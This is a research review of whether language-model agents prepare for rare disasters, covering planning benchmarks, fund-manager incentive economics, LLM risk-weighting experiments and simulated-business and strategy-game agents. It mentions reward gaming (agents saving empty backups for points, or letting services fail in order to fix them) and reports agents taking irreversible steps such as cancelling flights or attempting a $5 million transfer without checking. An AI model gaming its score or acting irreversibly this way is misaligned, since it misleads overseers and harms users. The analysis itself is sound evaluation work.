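Jin and colleagues did not test SAGA without the separate plans, so it is unclear whether the plans made the difference. SAGA also had the strongest military on average, so it did not simply build granaries instead of armies. A more informative test removed the cycle in which SAGA reviews its progress and sets new goals every six turns, such as finishing two granaries within ten turns. The number of buildings fell from 16.3 to 5.9, while average military strength rose, but by less than it varied between games. Jin and colleagues say that this version still reacted to threats but switched production before finishing buildings.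 Precautions like the backup probably depend even more on a standing goal, because no approaching army prompts the agent to take them.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) attributes agents' planning failures to the way they choose each step. It models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score, and proves that this policy can do arbitrarily badly if the score ignores the future. In the proof, the policy picks an action that looks better now but leads to nothing over one that looks worse but leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search, which follows several paths at once, doesn't solve the problem if it ranks paths by the same score, because enough high-scoring dead ends will displace the good path. Making the backup resembles the action that looks worse, since its only immediate effect is the loss of 1 unit.

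Wang and colleagues tested this on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. The agent could see everything it needed, and nothing depended on chance. In cases built to include a tempting wrong first step, the greedy agent took that step 55.6% of the time and beam search 71.9%. Looking two steps ahead reduced this to 23.6%. Their method, FLARE, simulates many paths up to three steps deep, scores each path as a whole and commits only to the next action. It took the wrong step 17.8% of the time. FLARE also recovered from 29.7% of first errors, compared with 5.4% for the greedy agent.

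Lookahead helps only if it reaches the payoff. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent looking k steps ahead in an episode of H steps can fall short of the best return by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward in a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The worst case places every reward just beyond the agent's view. With three steps of lookahead and 100-step episodes, the agent could miss 24 of the largest rewards. (They also say that one step of lookahead is enough to solve their two-action example, but their proof counts two rewards, which makes it two steps by the definition used in this formula.)

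A rare disaster is harder to plan for than these tasks because the agent has to simulate a future in which the disaster happens, and 100 random simulations of an episode have a 90% chance of all missing it. Whether reasoning is greedy is also debatable, since a model can think about later consequences before it acts. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a reinforcement-learning agent that reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, almost the same as FLARE's 77.8%.

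### Fund managers and voters

Investors have the same problem when they pay managers for short-term returns. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance and collect a sizable share of the fees meant for skilled managers. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates the method with an invented manager called Oz.

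Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells options that each oblige him to pay $1 million if a certain event happens within the year. The event has a 10% chance of happening, so he can sell each option for $100,000. He sells 111 of them and puts all the money into Treasury bills that pay 4%. Nine times out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million before fees. Otherwise, Oz pays out $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. On average, the fund earns roughly what Treasury bills alone would have earned. But Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a payout, and his expected fees over that time are more than $19 million.

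More generally, an unskilled manager can beat a benchmark by a fraction α every year for T years with probability (1 + α)⁻ᵀ. For 3% a year over ten years, that is 74%. Oz's record looks like an unprepared agent's, with steady small gains until a very large loss. Oz does this on purpose, but an agent can produce such a record without intending to. Foster and Young point out that an unskilled manager who believes he is talented harms investors just as much.

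Voters can create similar incentives for governments. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though $1 of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. An agent's score could have the same flaw if it gave points for repairing outages, because an agent that let the service fail and then fixed it could outscore one that had prevented the failure.

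### Longer records, deferred pay and better scores

Longer records help, but people often can't wait for them. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider an investor who starts with even odds that a manager is skilled. If the manager beats the market by 8% every year, the investor needs about 38 years of returns to be 95% sure of the manager's skill. A designer with a fast simulator can get long records sooner. In the selection example, extending the tests to just under 10,000 episodes per agent reduces the chance of an unprepared winner to about 2.5%. If the disaster were 1,000 times rarer and its loss 1,000 times larger, the same reliability would take almost 10 million episodes per agent.

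Noe and Young show that deferring pay may barely change the incentive to take hidden risks, even though it gives those risks more time to appear. They describe a trader who beats the market by 5% a year while running a 5% annual risk of losing everything, and who receives 20% of the gains as a bonus. Over five years, his expected bonuses total about 4.3% of the original fund whether he is paid yearly or once at the end, because the gains compound before the single payment and make up for the added risk of getting nothing.

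Other economists see some room for better contracts. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes contracts meant to remove the incentive to fake skill by risking rare, large losses. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, find that moderate deferral of pay reliably makes bank managers put more effort into managing risk only if they have good enough alternatives elsewhere, and that strict deferral backfires. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is to score it later. Later scoring helps if the episode used to end too soon, but it doesn't make a rare disaster much more likely to appear in a short test.

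Penalties should work better on agents than on fund managers. Foster and Young show in the 2007 paper that a penalty harsh enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones, because the skilled managers would have to set aside money they could otherwise invest profitably. An AI agent can't turn down the job, so the designer can apply the full penalty of 5,000.

Rewarding the absence of disasters is less promising. In another of Noe and Young's examples, a bank has a 1% chance of collapse unless its risk manager stays vigilant, which takes effort the manager values at £10,000. A careless manager would still collect a bonus for the bank's survival 99% of the time, so the bonus has to be £1 million to make vigilance worthwhile. By the same calculation, a designer would have to give a reward of 1,000 units for every episode without a loss to make the 1-unit backup worthwhile.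 The designer can freely set a reward that large, but the learner still has to notice that it misses the reward once in 1,000 episodes without the backup.

The most effective change is to score agents on their actions instead of their outcomes. A designer who knows the odds can subtract the expected loss of 5 units from the score for every unprotected episode, whether or not the disaster strikes. Over 100 episodes, unprepared agents then score 500 and prepared agents score 900, and the ranking is correct from the first episode. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* reaches a similar conclusion about finance, where postponed or recoverable bonuses don't stop managers from gaming their fees unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

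This kind of score works only for disasters that the designer has thought of. The designer needs only a rough estimate of the odds, but also has to check that the backups can be restored, because an agent that earns points just for making backups could learn to save empty files.

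## How language models weigh rare losses in repeated choices

A language-model agent often has to decide whether to take a precaution in a job its training never covered. It then relies on the text in its context, which might be a manual that states the odds, a log of earlier runs, or both. People tend to make opposite mistakes with these two kinds of information.

### Described and experienced risks in people

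In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people who read the odds and then choose once tend to give rare events more weight than the probabilities justify. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, cite Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig and colleagues (2004), who found that people who learn the odds by trying the options choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

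Described risks are not reliably overweighted when their probability is very small. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that people seem either to greatly exaggerate such probabilities or to round them down to zero. The one-in-1,000 probability of disaster in the running example may well be small enough for this to apply.

Insurance records suggest that many people round small risks down to zero. *InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government estimate that the national flood insurance program covers 18% of properties in high-risk flood zones and 4% elsewhere. A recent flood makes people more likely to buy insurance, but the effect usually fades within a few years. Low coverage doesn't prove neglect, since some owners may find the premium too high or expect government relief. But Trout also lists biases that would reduce coverage. For example,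 people who know the average risk often believe that their own is lower, and people underrate dangers that don't come easily to mind. Firms have these biases too, although older firms in industries that have been through a catastrophe manage such risks better.

### A hundred choices with a rare loss

Horowitz and Plonsky tested whether language models behave like people when they learn from experience. They used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each agent chose between two options 100 times. It had no information about the payoffs at the start, but after every choice it was shown the payoffs of both options. Forty agents of each model did each task as an ordinary chat, and another forty did it with the full history of choices and payoffs repeated in every prompt. For comparison, 110 people each did one task.

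Two of the four tasks had a rare outcome, and in both the alternative to the gamble was a certain payoff of zero.

| | Rare loss | Rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) |
| Average payoff of the gamble | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| **How often they gambled** | | |
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history | 74% | 16% |
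| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full history | 90% | 33% |

People and models mostly accepted the gamble that loses on average and rejected the one that wins on average, though GPT-4o mini accepted the second about half the time in the chat format. In both tasks, they chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. A preference for risk can't explain both results.

The models seem to do this for a different reason than people do. After the gamble lost 10, the models mostly avoided it in the next round, but one round later they chose it almost as often as before. Horowitz and Plonsky conclude that the models mainly follow the most recent result. An agent that always picked whichever option paid more in the last round would gamble 90% of the time, because the gamble pays more in 90% of rounds. In the rare-loss task, that rule matched between 81% and 98% of the models' choices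 and 67% of people's. People were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss, then gradually became more careful, as if another loss were due.

The habit persisted even though the full history was in the prompt and the models could have worked out both averages from it. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that a system built to predict the next word may naturally rely on the latest text, but they didn't test this. Each agent saw about ten losses, so the problem wasn't a lack of data, as it was for the learners described earlier, which had met few disasters or none.

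The bias is real but smaller than it looks from the percentages. The gamble loses so little on average that it has a 45% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. An agent that always chose the option with the better record so far would therefore gamble in about half the rounds.

In the running example, an agent that could see what both choices would have earned in the last episode, and picked the better one, would make a backup only in the episode after a disaster. Since the disasters are independent, a backup is no more useful then than at any other time. The agent would average 5.004 units per episode, compared with 5 for one that never makes a backup and 9 for one that always does.

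Larger models from about the same time did better in a different test. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card, but their penalties make them lose money in the long run. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all avoided these decks better than people did. The frequency of penalties still affected the models' choices. People drew about equally from the two good decks, while three models preferred the one with rarer penalties and two preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties.

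### Stated odds and outcome histories

An agent with a log reads about past outcomes instead of experiencing them. To test how such records affect decisions, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices in two forms. One form stated the odds, for example a 10% chance of losing 7 against a 20% chance of losing 4. The other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. They then measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an ideal agent that maximizes the average payoff.

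Across both forms combined, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations with the ideal agent of between 0.86 and 1. These were the leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. People had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked choices on which people tend to depart from the average.

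All of these leading models moved away from the ideal agent when they read histories instead of odds. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Reasoning ability didn't always prevent this shift, since most of the smaller open reasoning models also shifted a lot. People, by contrast, moved closer to the ideal agent.

Some of the gap may arise because short histories can omit the rare loss. A loss with a 10% chance is missing from 12% of histories of 20 outcomes, so even a perfect reader would sometimes be misled. Many of the models chose better with 100 outcomes than with 20. The study included no outcome with a chance below 10%, which is a hundred times the chance of the disaster in the running example.

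### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o mini is a poor guide to current models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), it chose gambles with a lower average payoff than the safe alternative 54% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.2. These differences make it doubtful that Horowitz and Plonsky's percentages still apply, but they don't show that newer models handle rare losses well, because the gambles had even odds.

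In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether one piece of bad luck would change the next choice made by 11 more recent models. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools, and a log showed each tool's success rate over at least 180 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The model then read that the better tool had just failed by chance, and had to choose a tool for the next run.

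With an irrelevant note in memory, models switched to the worse tool only 0.4% of the time on average. This is very different from the one-round reaction of the 2024 models, although the log included totals, so the models didn't have to count. The note affected switching more than the failure did. When the note was a lesson the same model had written after the failure, the switching rate rose to 11.6%, even though the lesson contained no new evidence about the tools.

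Switching rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max switched 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Wording also seemed to matter. The lesson raised the switching rate by about 4 percentage points in tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by about 18 points in the others. Switching is not clearly a mistake in those other tasks, since a recent failure could be a sign that the tool is broken. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the overall rate to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after both successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

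A bad choice that happens to work is a closer parallel to skipping the backup. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again only 0.4% of the time when given a lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. This is encouraging, but the log showed that tool failing in at least 30% of its runs. A log of unprotected episodes would show failures in about 0.1% of them, and often no failures.

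### When the prompt describes the danger

Models often buy protection readily when a prompt draws attention to a risk. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen3-8B to make decisions for 300 simulated firms, which could use AI tools and insure themselves against the resulting losses. After 300 simulated days, 82% of all firms and 97% of those using AI had insurance. The firms also knew about their own past losses and other firms' claims, so they weren't responding only to a description of the risk. But the high uptake doesn't show that they calculated well. They paid $7.8 million in premiums and got back $4.7 million in claims, although average bankruptcies fell from 4.3 to 1.3. The backup, by contrast, saves five times its price on average.

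Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.3 70B to role-play various US Gulf Coast residents and give the probability that they would buy flood insurance. It usually answered about 80%, compared with a survey-based benchmark of about 25%. The model could correctly rank which people were more likely to buy, but it gave the same 80% for every level of income and education. Geng and colleagues call this a "knowledge-to-action gap". However, the task was to predict what people do, and people may well buy too little insurance. The study therefore shows that the model predicted poorly and mostly overestimated how cautious people would be.

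Such caution may have little to do with the odds. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which copies of a model pay into a shared fund to avert a catastrophe. The prompt states how likely the catastrophe is if the fund misses its target. At a probability of 10%, the best policy is to pay nothing, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna usually paid enough to reach the target and lost close to half of what they could have earned. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all ten games even when the catastrophe was impossible, while Qwen3-235B reached it in none of ten games when the catastrophe was certain. In the running example, an agent that always pays would look well prepared, but it would also buy the backup when the loss is only 500.

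Some models also fail to act on their own probability estimates. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They asked each model for a probability, then stated the costs in various ways, including as an insurance decision. Without further training, the models often made choices that were inconsistent with their stated probabilities, and changed those probabilities when they were given the payoffs. Yamin and colleagues describe the leading models as imperfect but fairly coherent.

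Findings differ on how models treat small probabilities stated in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite earlier work in which models overweighted them, as people do. But in a second gambling test by Li and colleagues, all five models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were.

The text in a model's prompt can also change how heavily it weighs losses. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o normally weighed losses about 9% more heavily than gains. After it was given the abstract of a study reporting that people strongly dislike losses, it weighed them 79% more heavily, even though the abstract described this dislike as a bias. The prompt had told the model to answer using only the text provided, so part of the change may have come from following that instruction.

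### A manual against a quiet log

Suppose an agent's manual gives a server failure rate of one in 1,000 runs, and the agent's log shows 500 runs without a failure. The log doesn't contradict the manual, since at that rate most logs of 500 runs would contain no failures. An agent that relies on the manual makes the backup, but one that relies on the log's average or its latest entry does not.

A log with no failures should lower the estimated failure rate, but usually only slightly. If the manual's figure comes from 10 failures in 10,000 runs, adding the log's 500 runs makes it 10 in 10,500, or about 0.00095. That is still almost five times the break-even probability. Dropping the backup would make sense only after about 40,000 logged runs without a failure. If the manual's figure rests on a single failure in 1,000 runs, about 4,000 would be enough. At the stated failure rate, there is less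 than a 2% chance of seeing no failures in 4,000 runs.

None of these experiments gave a model both a stated risk of one in 1,000 and a record with no failures, so it is hard to say what a current agent would do. The 2024 models would probably have relied on the log of successes and skipped the backup. A leading reasoning model seems more likely to make the backup, especially if the prompt gives the failure rate next to the total number of runs instead of listing 500 successes one by one. Notes that agents write for themselves are a likely weak point. A note such as "the run finished fine without a backup" is true, but an agent that reads it without the manual doesn't see the failure rate. An agent that has encountered server failures only in its training text is in much the same position, unless it recalls them.

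## Whether language-model agents prepare in long simulations

To keep a reserve, an agent has to notice that it needs one, build it while business is good, and then leave it unspent for months. Researchers have put language-model agents in charge of simulated companies, civilizations and towns to test whether they can do this.

Many of these agents go bankrupt or lose, but neglect of rare disasters is only one possible cause. An agent can also fail because it stops checking its situation, or because it handles long tasks badly regardless of the danger. The agents' logs and the frequency of the danger help to distinguish these causes. Ignoring something that happens in most runs is a different problem from ignoring something that happens once in 1,000.

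### Eleven years as a finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. The economy follows real data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates removed, and random changes in margins, growth and collections make each run different. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

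Each month the agent either closes the books to produce accurate financial statements, asks for money, or passes. It can also make up to 20 tool calls a month, for example to check the cash balance or forecast cash flow. Requests for money often fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested one to six months later, so the agent has to ask well before it needs the money. Loans are easier to get but carry interest. Selling shares has no running cost, but each successful sale cuts the next one's chance of success by a quarter.

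Han and colleagues tested 11 models and two finance professionals.

| | Runs survived | Average months survived | Average money raised ($ million) | Months passed without acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 100% | 131 | 207.1 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 92.4 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 61.9 | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 73.0 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 95% |
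| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 68 | 26.7 | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 31.3 | 70% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 50 | 11.4 | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 1.7 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 5.5 | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 93% |

Han and colleagues report that 16% of the models' runs survived, but the 11 models' survival rates average about 19%. Their 26% average also includes the professionals. Gemini's 50% survival rate can't come from five runs, the number they report for each model. The spread of its results fits two runs, which would bring the total for all models to nine survivals in 52 runs, or 17%.

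Qwen3.5-9B's lead over the much larger Qwen3.5-397B is also less certain than it looks. The smaller model survived four of its five runs, and the larger model survived one of five. If the two were equally good, the smaller one would still get a lead this large by chance about one time in ten. The newest models tested are from early 2026, so they predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

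### Why the lenders ran out of money

Llama-3.3-70B never raised money, but its cash still rose to an average peak of $38.8 million before running out in all five runs. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.4's cash also climbed early, from $15 million to $40.3 million by month 24. It then fell to $1.9 million in month 34, recovered to $15 million by month 52 and ran out in month 59. An agent that judged the company by its bank balance would have seen two good years and little reason to raise money.

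Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when Han and colleagues say economic conditions turned from favorable to adverse. But Qwen3.5-397B went bankrupt in month 33 in the run they describe, and GPT-5.4 almost did a month later. On the calendar of the original data, month 60 is January 2020, so most of the agents failed before the pandemic recession. Bankruptcy seems to have been the normal result of not raising money. The five models that raised the least, all under $12 million on average, never survived. (Part of that pattern works the other way, since a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money.)

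Agents could also raise money with little penalty to their score. The final score is five times the last year's revenue, plus cash, minus $5,000 for each tool call. Money from selling shares therefore adds to the score dollar for dollar, and diluting existing owners does not lower it. If the running example worked like this, the server would fail in nearly every episode and the backup would earn money. An agent that fails under these conditions has done badly on both safety and score, rather than trading one for the other.

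In the detailed run, GPT-5.4 first found that the business had generated only $170,000 in operating cash over the past year, while loan growth had used up $52.1 million. It concluded that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. It then ran a forecast with a default interest rate, even though it had just found that this rate didn't match the market. The forecast showed cash doubling within a year, and the agent abandoned that conclusion. Over the next 26 months it made 11 tool calls and passed every time.

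Even the near-bankruptcy in month 34 didn't change this. In month 58, with $0.55 million left, the agent wrote that cash was healthy at $6.3 million, the previous month's balance, and that it should avoid unnecessary dilution or debt. The agent's conversation history resets every month and only its own notes carry over, which may be why it relied on old figures. One cash check a month would have cost $660,000 over the run, less than 1% of Qwen3.5-9B's average score. Han and colleagues describe this as a failure to stay engaged rather than poor judgment, which mostly fits the log. But the agent also showed poor judgment when it dropped a correct diagnosis because of one doubtful forecast.

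Qwen3.5-397B had nearly the opposite problem. It ran 26 forecasts in its first 18 months, but it based them on its own optimistic assumptions and never closed the books or opened the company's financial documents. It used fundraising as a rescue instead of a precaution, asking for money only in month 33, when it had $261,000 left and new funding could take six months to arrive.

Qwen3.5-9B, the one model that usually survived, may not have been preparing either. Early in the run that Han and colleagues quote, it also rated the risk as low. By month 3 it requested money because the loan portfolio was shrinking, in order to "grow the portfolio aggressively". The resulting reserve protected the company as well as a deliberate one would have. But an agent that raises money to grow has no similar reason to buy a backup, because a backup brings no growth.

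The professionals are the best evidence that preparation was possible. They built up more than $150 million, mostly in the first 20 months, and their cash never fell far below the starting $15 million. Each requested money only four or five times. However, two experts with the same lengths of experience as the professionals, more than 8 and more than 14 years, also checked the simulator's full trajectories for realism. If they were the same two people and checked the trajectories before taking part, they may have known that a downturn was coming.

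### Checking for danger

GPT-5.4 could have seen its falling cash balance by calling one tool. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to the strategy game Civilization VI through 76 tools that return text, and an agent has to call them for almost all its information about the game. A person playing sees the map and the scores on the screen, but the agent learns how close a rival is to winning only if it calls the tool for that. Rivals can win in several ways, including by spreading their religion, which an agent can easily overlook while managing its own cities.

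Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight games each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi K2.5 played one. The agents won three of the 23 games. Andrews and colleagues gave every agent a playbook that explained the problem and advised checking all players' progress toward victory every 20 turns, but the agents checked every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed the threat. In eight, the agent did not check during the last 20 turns.

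| | Defeats | No check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Such long intervals between checks would by themselves produce about eight misses. An agent that checks every 30 turns, whatever the danger, misses a 20-turn window a third of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns misses it almost three-quarters of the time. The observed 40% falls within that range, so the misses add little to the finding that the agents checked too rarely. They do fit another of Andrews and colleagues' findings, that the agents did not monitor more as the end of the game approached.

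It is less clear that checking would have helped. In the other 12 defeats, the agent did check during the last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues say they haven't shown that more monitoring prevents defeats, and that their sample is too small and uneven to rank the models. They also didn't compare the agents with a simple scripted player using the same tools. They had softened the firmer rules of an earlier playbook into advice, so an agent that checked every 40 turns had not broken an instruction.

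A related weakness is that the agents often didn't carry out plans they wrote in their diaries. Andrews and colleagues collected 142 of these plans, all for the next few turns, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the agents carried them out. The agents carried out 58% within ten turns and 63% within 20, with partly completed plans counted as half. One of the plans they left undone was to check progress toward victory. The measure doesn't distinguish plans the agents forgot from plans they decided to drop, so some of the others may have been sensible to abandon.

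Monitoring is a form of preparedness, so these results are relevant to precaution. But a rival's victory ended 20 of the 23 games, and the playbook had warned the agents about it. They still checked for it too rarely, which is a problem of attention. An agent that neglects such a common danger would probably do even worse with a server that fails once in 1,000 runs, because it would have fewer reminders.

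### Remembering which clients cause losses

An agent that notices a danger must also remember it. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup, with $200,000 and eight employees, for a year in three versions of the simulation. The agent earns money by accepting tasks from six clients and assigning employees to them. About a third of the clients are traps that offer attractive pay. Once the agent accepts a task from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. An agent that misses the deadline pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward.

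The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a notepad that it can write in at any time. If it doesn't write down which clients caused failures, it loses that information after 20 turns. The game-playing networks described earlier forgot catastrophes in a similar way, but this agent can prevent the loss by writing one line.

In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not name any client to avoid in its notes. Half of the models accepted tasks from the bad clients more often than if they had chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 accepted such tasks far less often, and each ended with more than $1 million on average. Only two other models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

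He and colleagues call notepad use the strongest predictor of success, but writing notes was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notepad more often than GLM-5 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it wrote down a correct formula for whether a task could be finished on time and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. Grok 4.20 recorded that it had one month of money left, and then, with six days left, took a task from a client whose tasks it had never completed successfully. Even Claude Opus 4.6 once accepted a task from a client on its own blacklist.

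He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. The agent's instructions were to always have tasks running and to run several at once when possible, which may have caused part of the gap. Sonnet's rule of one task at a time conflicted with those instructions, so the model was arguably following its prompt when it dropped the rule. In ordinary deployments, a prompt that stresses speed or output could similarly lead an agent to drop a precaution it had worked out for itself.

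A longer memory did not reliably help. When He and colleagues let four of the models see 30 turns instead of 20, three did better, but GPT-5.4 did worse. All four declined when they could see even more turns. Forgetting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

The bad clients are hidden but common, and their tasks almost always fail, so an agent can identify one from the client's record after two or three failures. A server that fails once in 1,000 runs would never show such a pattern, so an agent would need to have written down the failure rate from the manual. He et al. note that their simulation includes no random outside shocks. The study is mainly evidence about whether agents keep and follow lessons, which they also need to do for rare disasters.

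### Judging whether a precaution will work

Agents can also skip a precaution because they think it is useless. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested how well language models predict events in the strategy game Freeciv, but they also had stronger models advise an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as it played. In one game, the agent had 83 gold and nine cities, two of them undefended, and an enemy army was close. The agent wrote that it was certain to lose both undefended cities whatever it did, and it decided to buy nothing.

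Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the agent had misread the number. A calculator in the simulation had given a 100% chance of losing each city if the enemy attacked it, not a 100% chance of an attack. Opus also recommended buying one more defender for a third city, which would reduce the chance of losing that city in an attack from 81% to 3%. The agent bought the defender for 60 gold and moved another unit into one of the empty cities.

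Li and colleagues then played the original and revised plans forward four times each for 20 turns. The agent kept an average of 1.75 cities and scored 102 with the original plan, compared with 3.75 cities and a score of 124 with the revised one. Reviewing its plan without outside advice had saved the agent no extra cities on average.

The agent misjudged how much a defender would help, which is a different error from the one the running example would suggest. The value of a precaution is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the precaution lowers its probability. An agent that believes it will lose a city with or without a defender therefore gives the defender no value, and skips it even though it has greatly overestimated the danger. Similarly, someone who assumed that backups never restore properly would refuse to pay for one, even while expecting the server to fail.

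Li and colleagues also describe a game in which caution lowered the agent's score. The agent had eight cities and 665 gold. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated a 7% chance of losing any city within 20 turns, but recommended city walls or more defenders, and higher taxes if the treasury ran low. The agent adopted the advice and raised taxes earlier than Sol had suggested, and its research slowed. It lost no cities under either plan, and scored 171.5 on average with Sol's advice, compared with 179.5 under the original plan.

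Four replays without a disaster are too few to show that the precautions were a mistake, because a 7% risk would produce no disaster in four replays about three-quarters of the time. The rule from the running example is a better guide. Even if the precautions had removed the whole 7% risk, giving up 8 points for them would have been worthwhile only if a disaster lowered the score by more than about 114 points. In the first game, losing about seven cities under the original plan lowered it by 59. By Sol's own estimate of the risk, Sol's advice therefore probably gave up too many points, and the original plan neglected nothing. The 8-point figure is also uncertain, because one replay of the original plan scored about 20 points more than the other three.

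Li and colleagues picked both games after seeing the results, so the games show how advice can help or hurt, but not how often it does. They replayed 36 games four times, including these two. Across all 36, advice from Opus raised the agent's score by an average of 1.3 points compared with reviewing its own plan, and advice from Sol raised it by 1.4. Both gains could be due to chance.

They also asked 11 models to predict how a change to a game, such as extra gold or a destroyed city, would affect it later. Most models guessed the direction of the effect better than chance. But when the models could see the whole map, all 11 predicted the size of the effects less accurately than if they had always guessed zero. Most overreacted, and they reacted to trivial changes as well as real ones. An agent with this fault might take too many precautions as easily as too few.

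### Steps that cannot be undone

A backup matters most just before an agent does something irreversible. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognize when they should hold back from such a step. Each of its 263 tasks has two versions. The agent should complete the first, but the second contains one change that makes completing it wrong, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks for clarification in the second, so one that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

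Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should not. On tasks with especially high stakes, the pass rate ranged from 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction. In another case, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. Reading the whole request or checking that a seat is available before cancelling costs almost nothing, so the agents weren't saving money by skipping these precautions.

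The models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only involved looking up information. An agent that is no more careful about deleting a file than reading it seems unlikely to back the file up first. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate how agents respond to irreversible steps.

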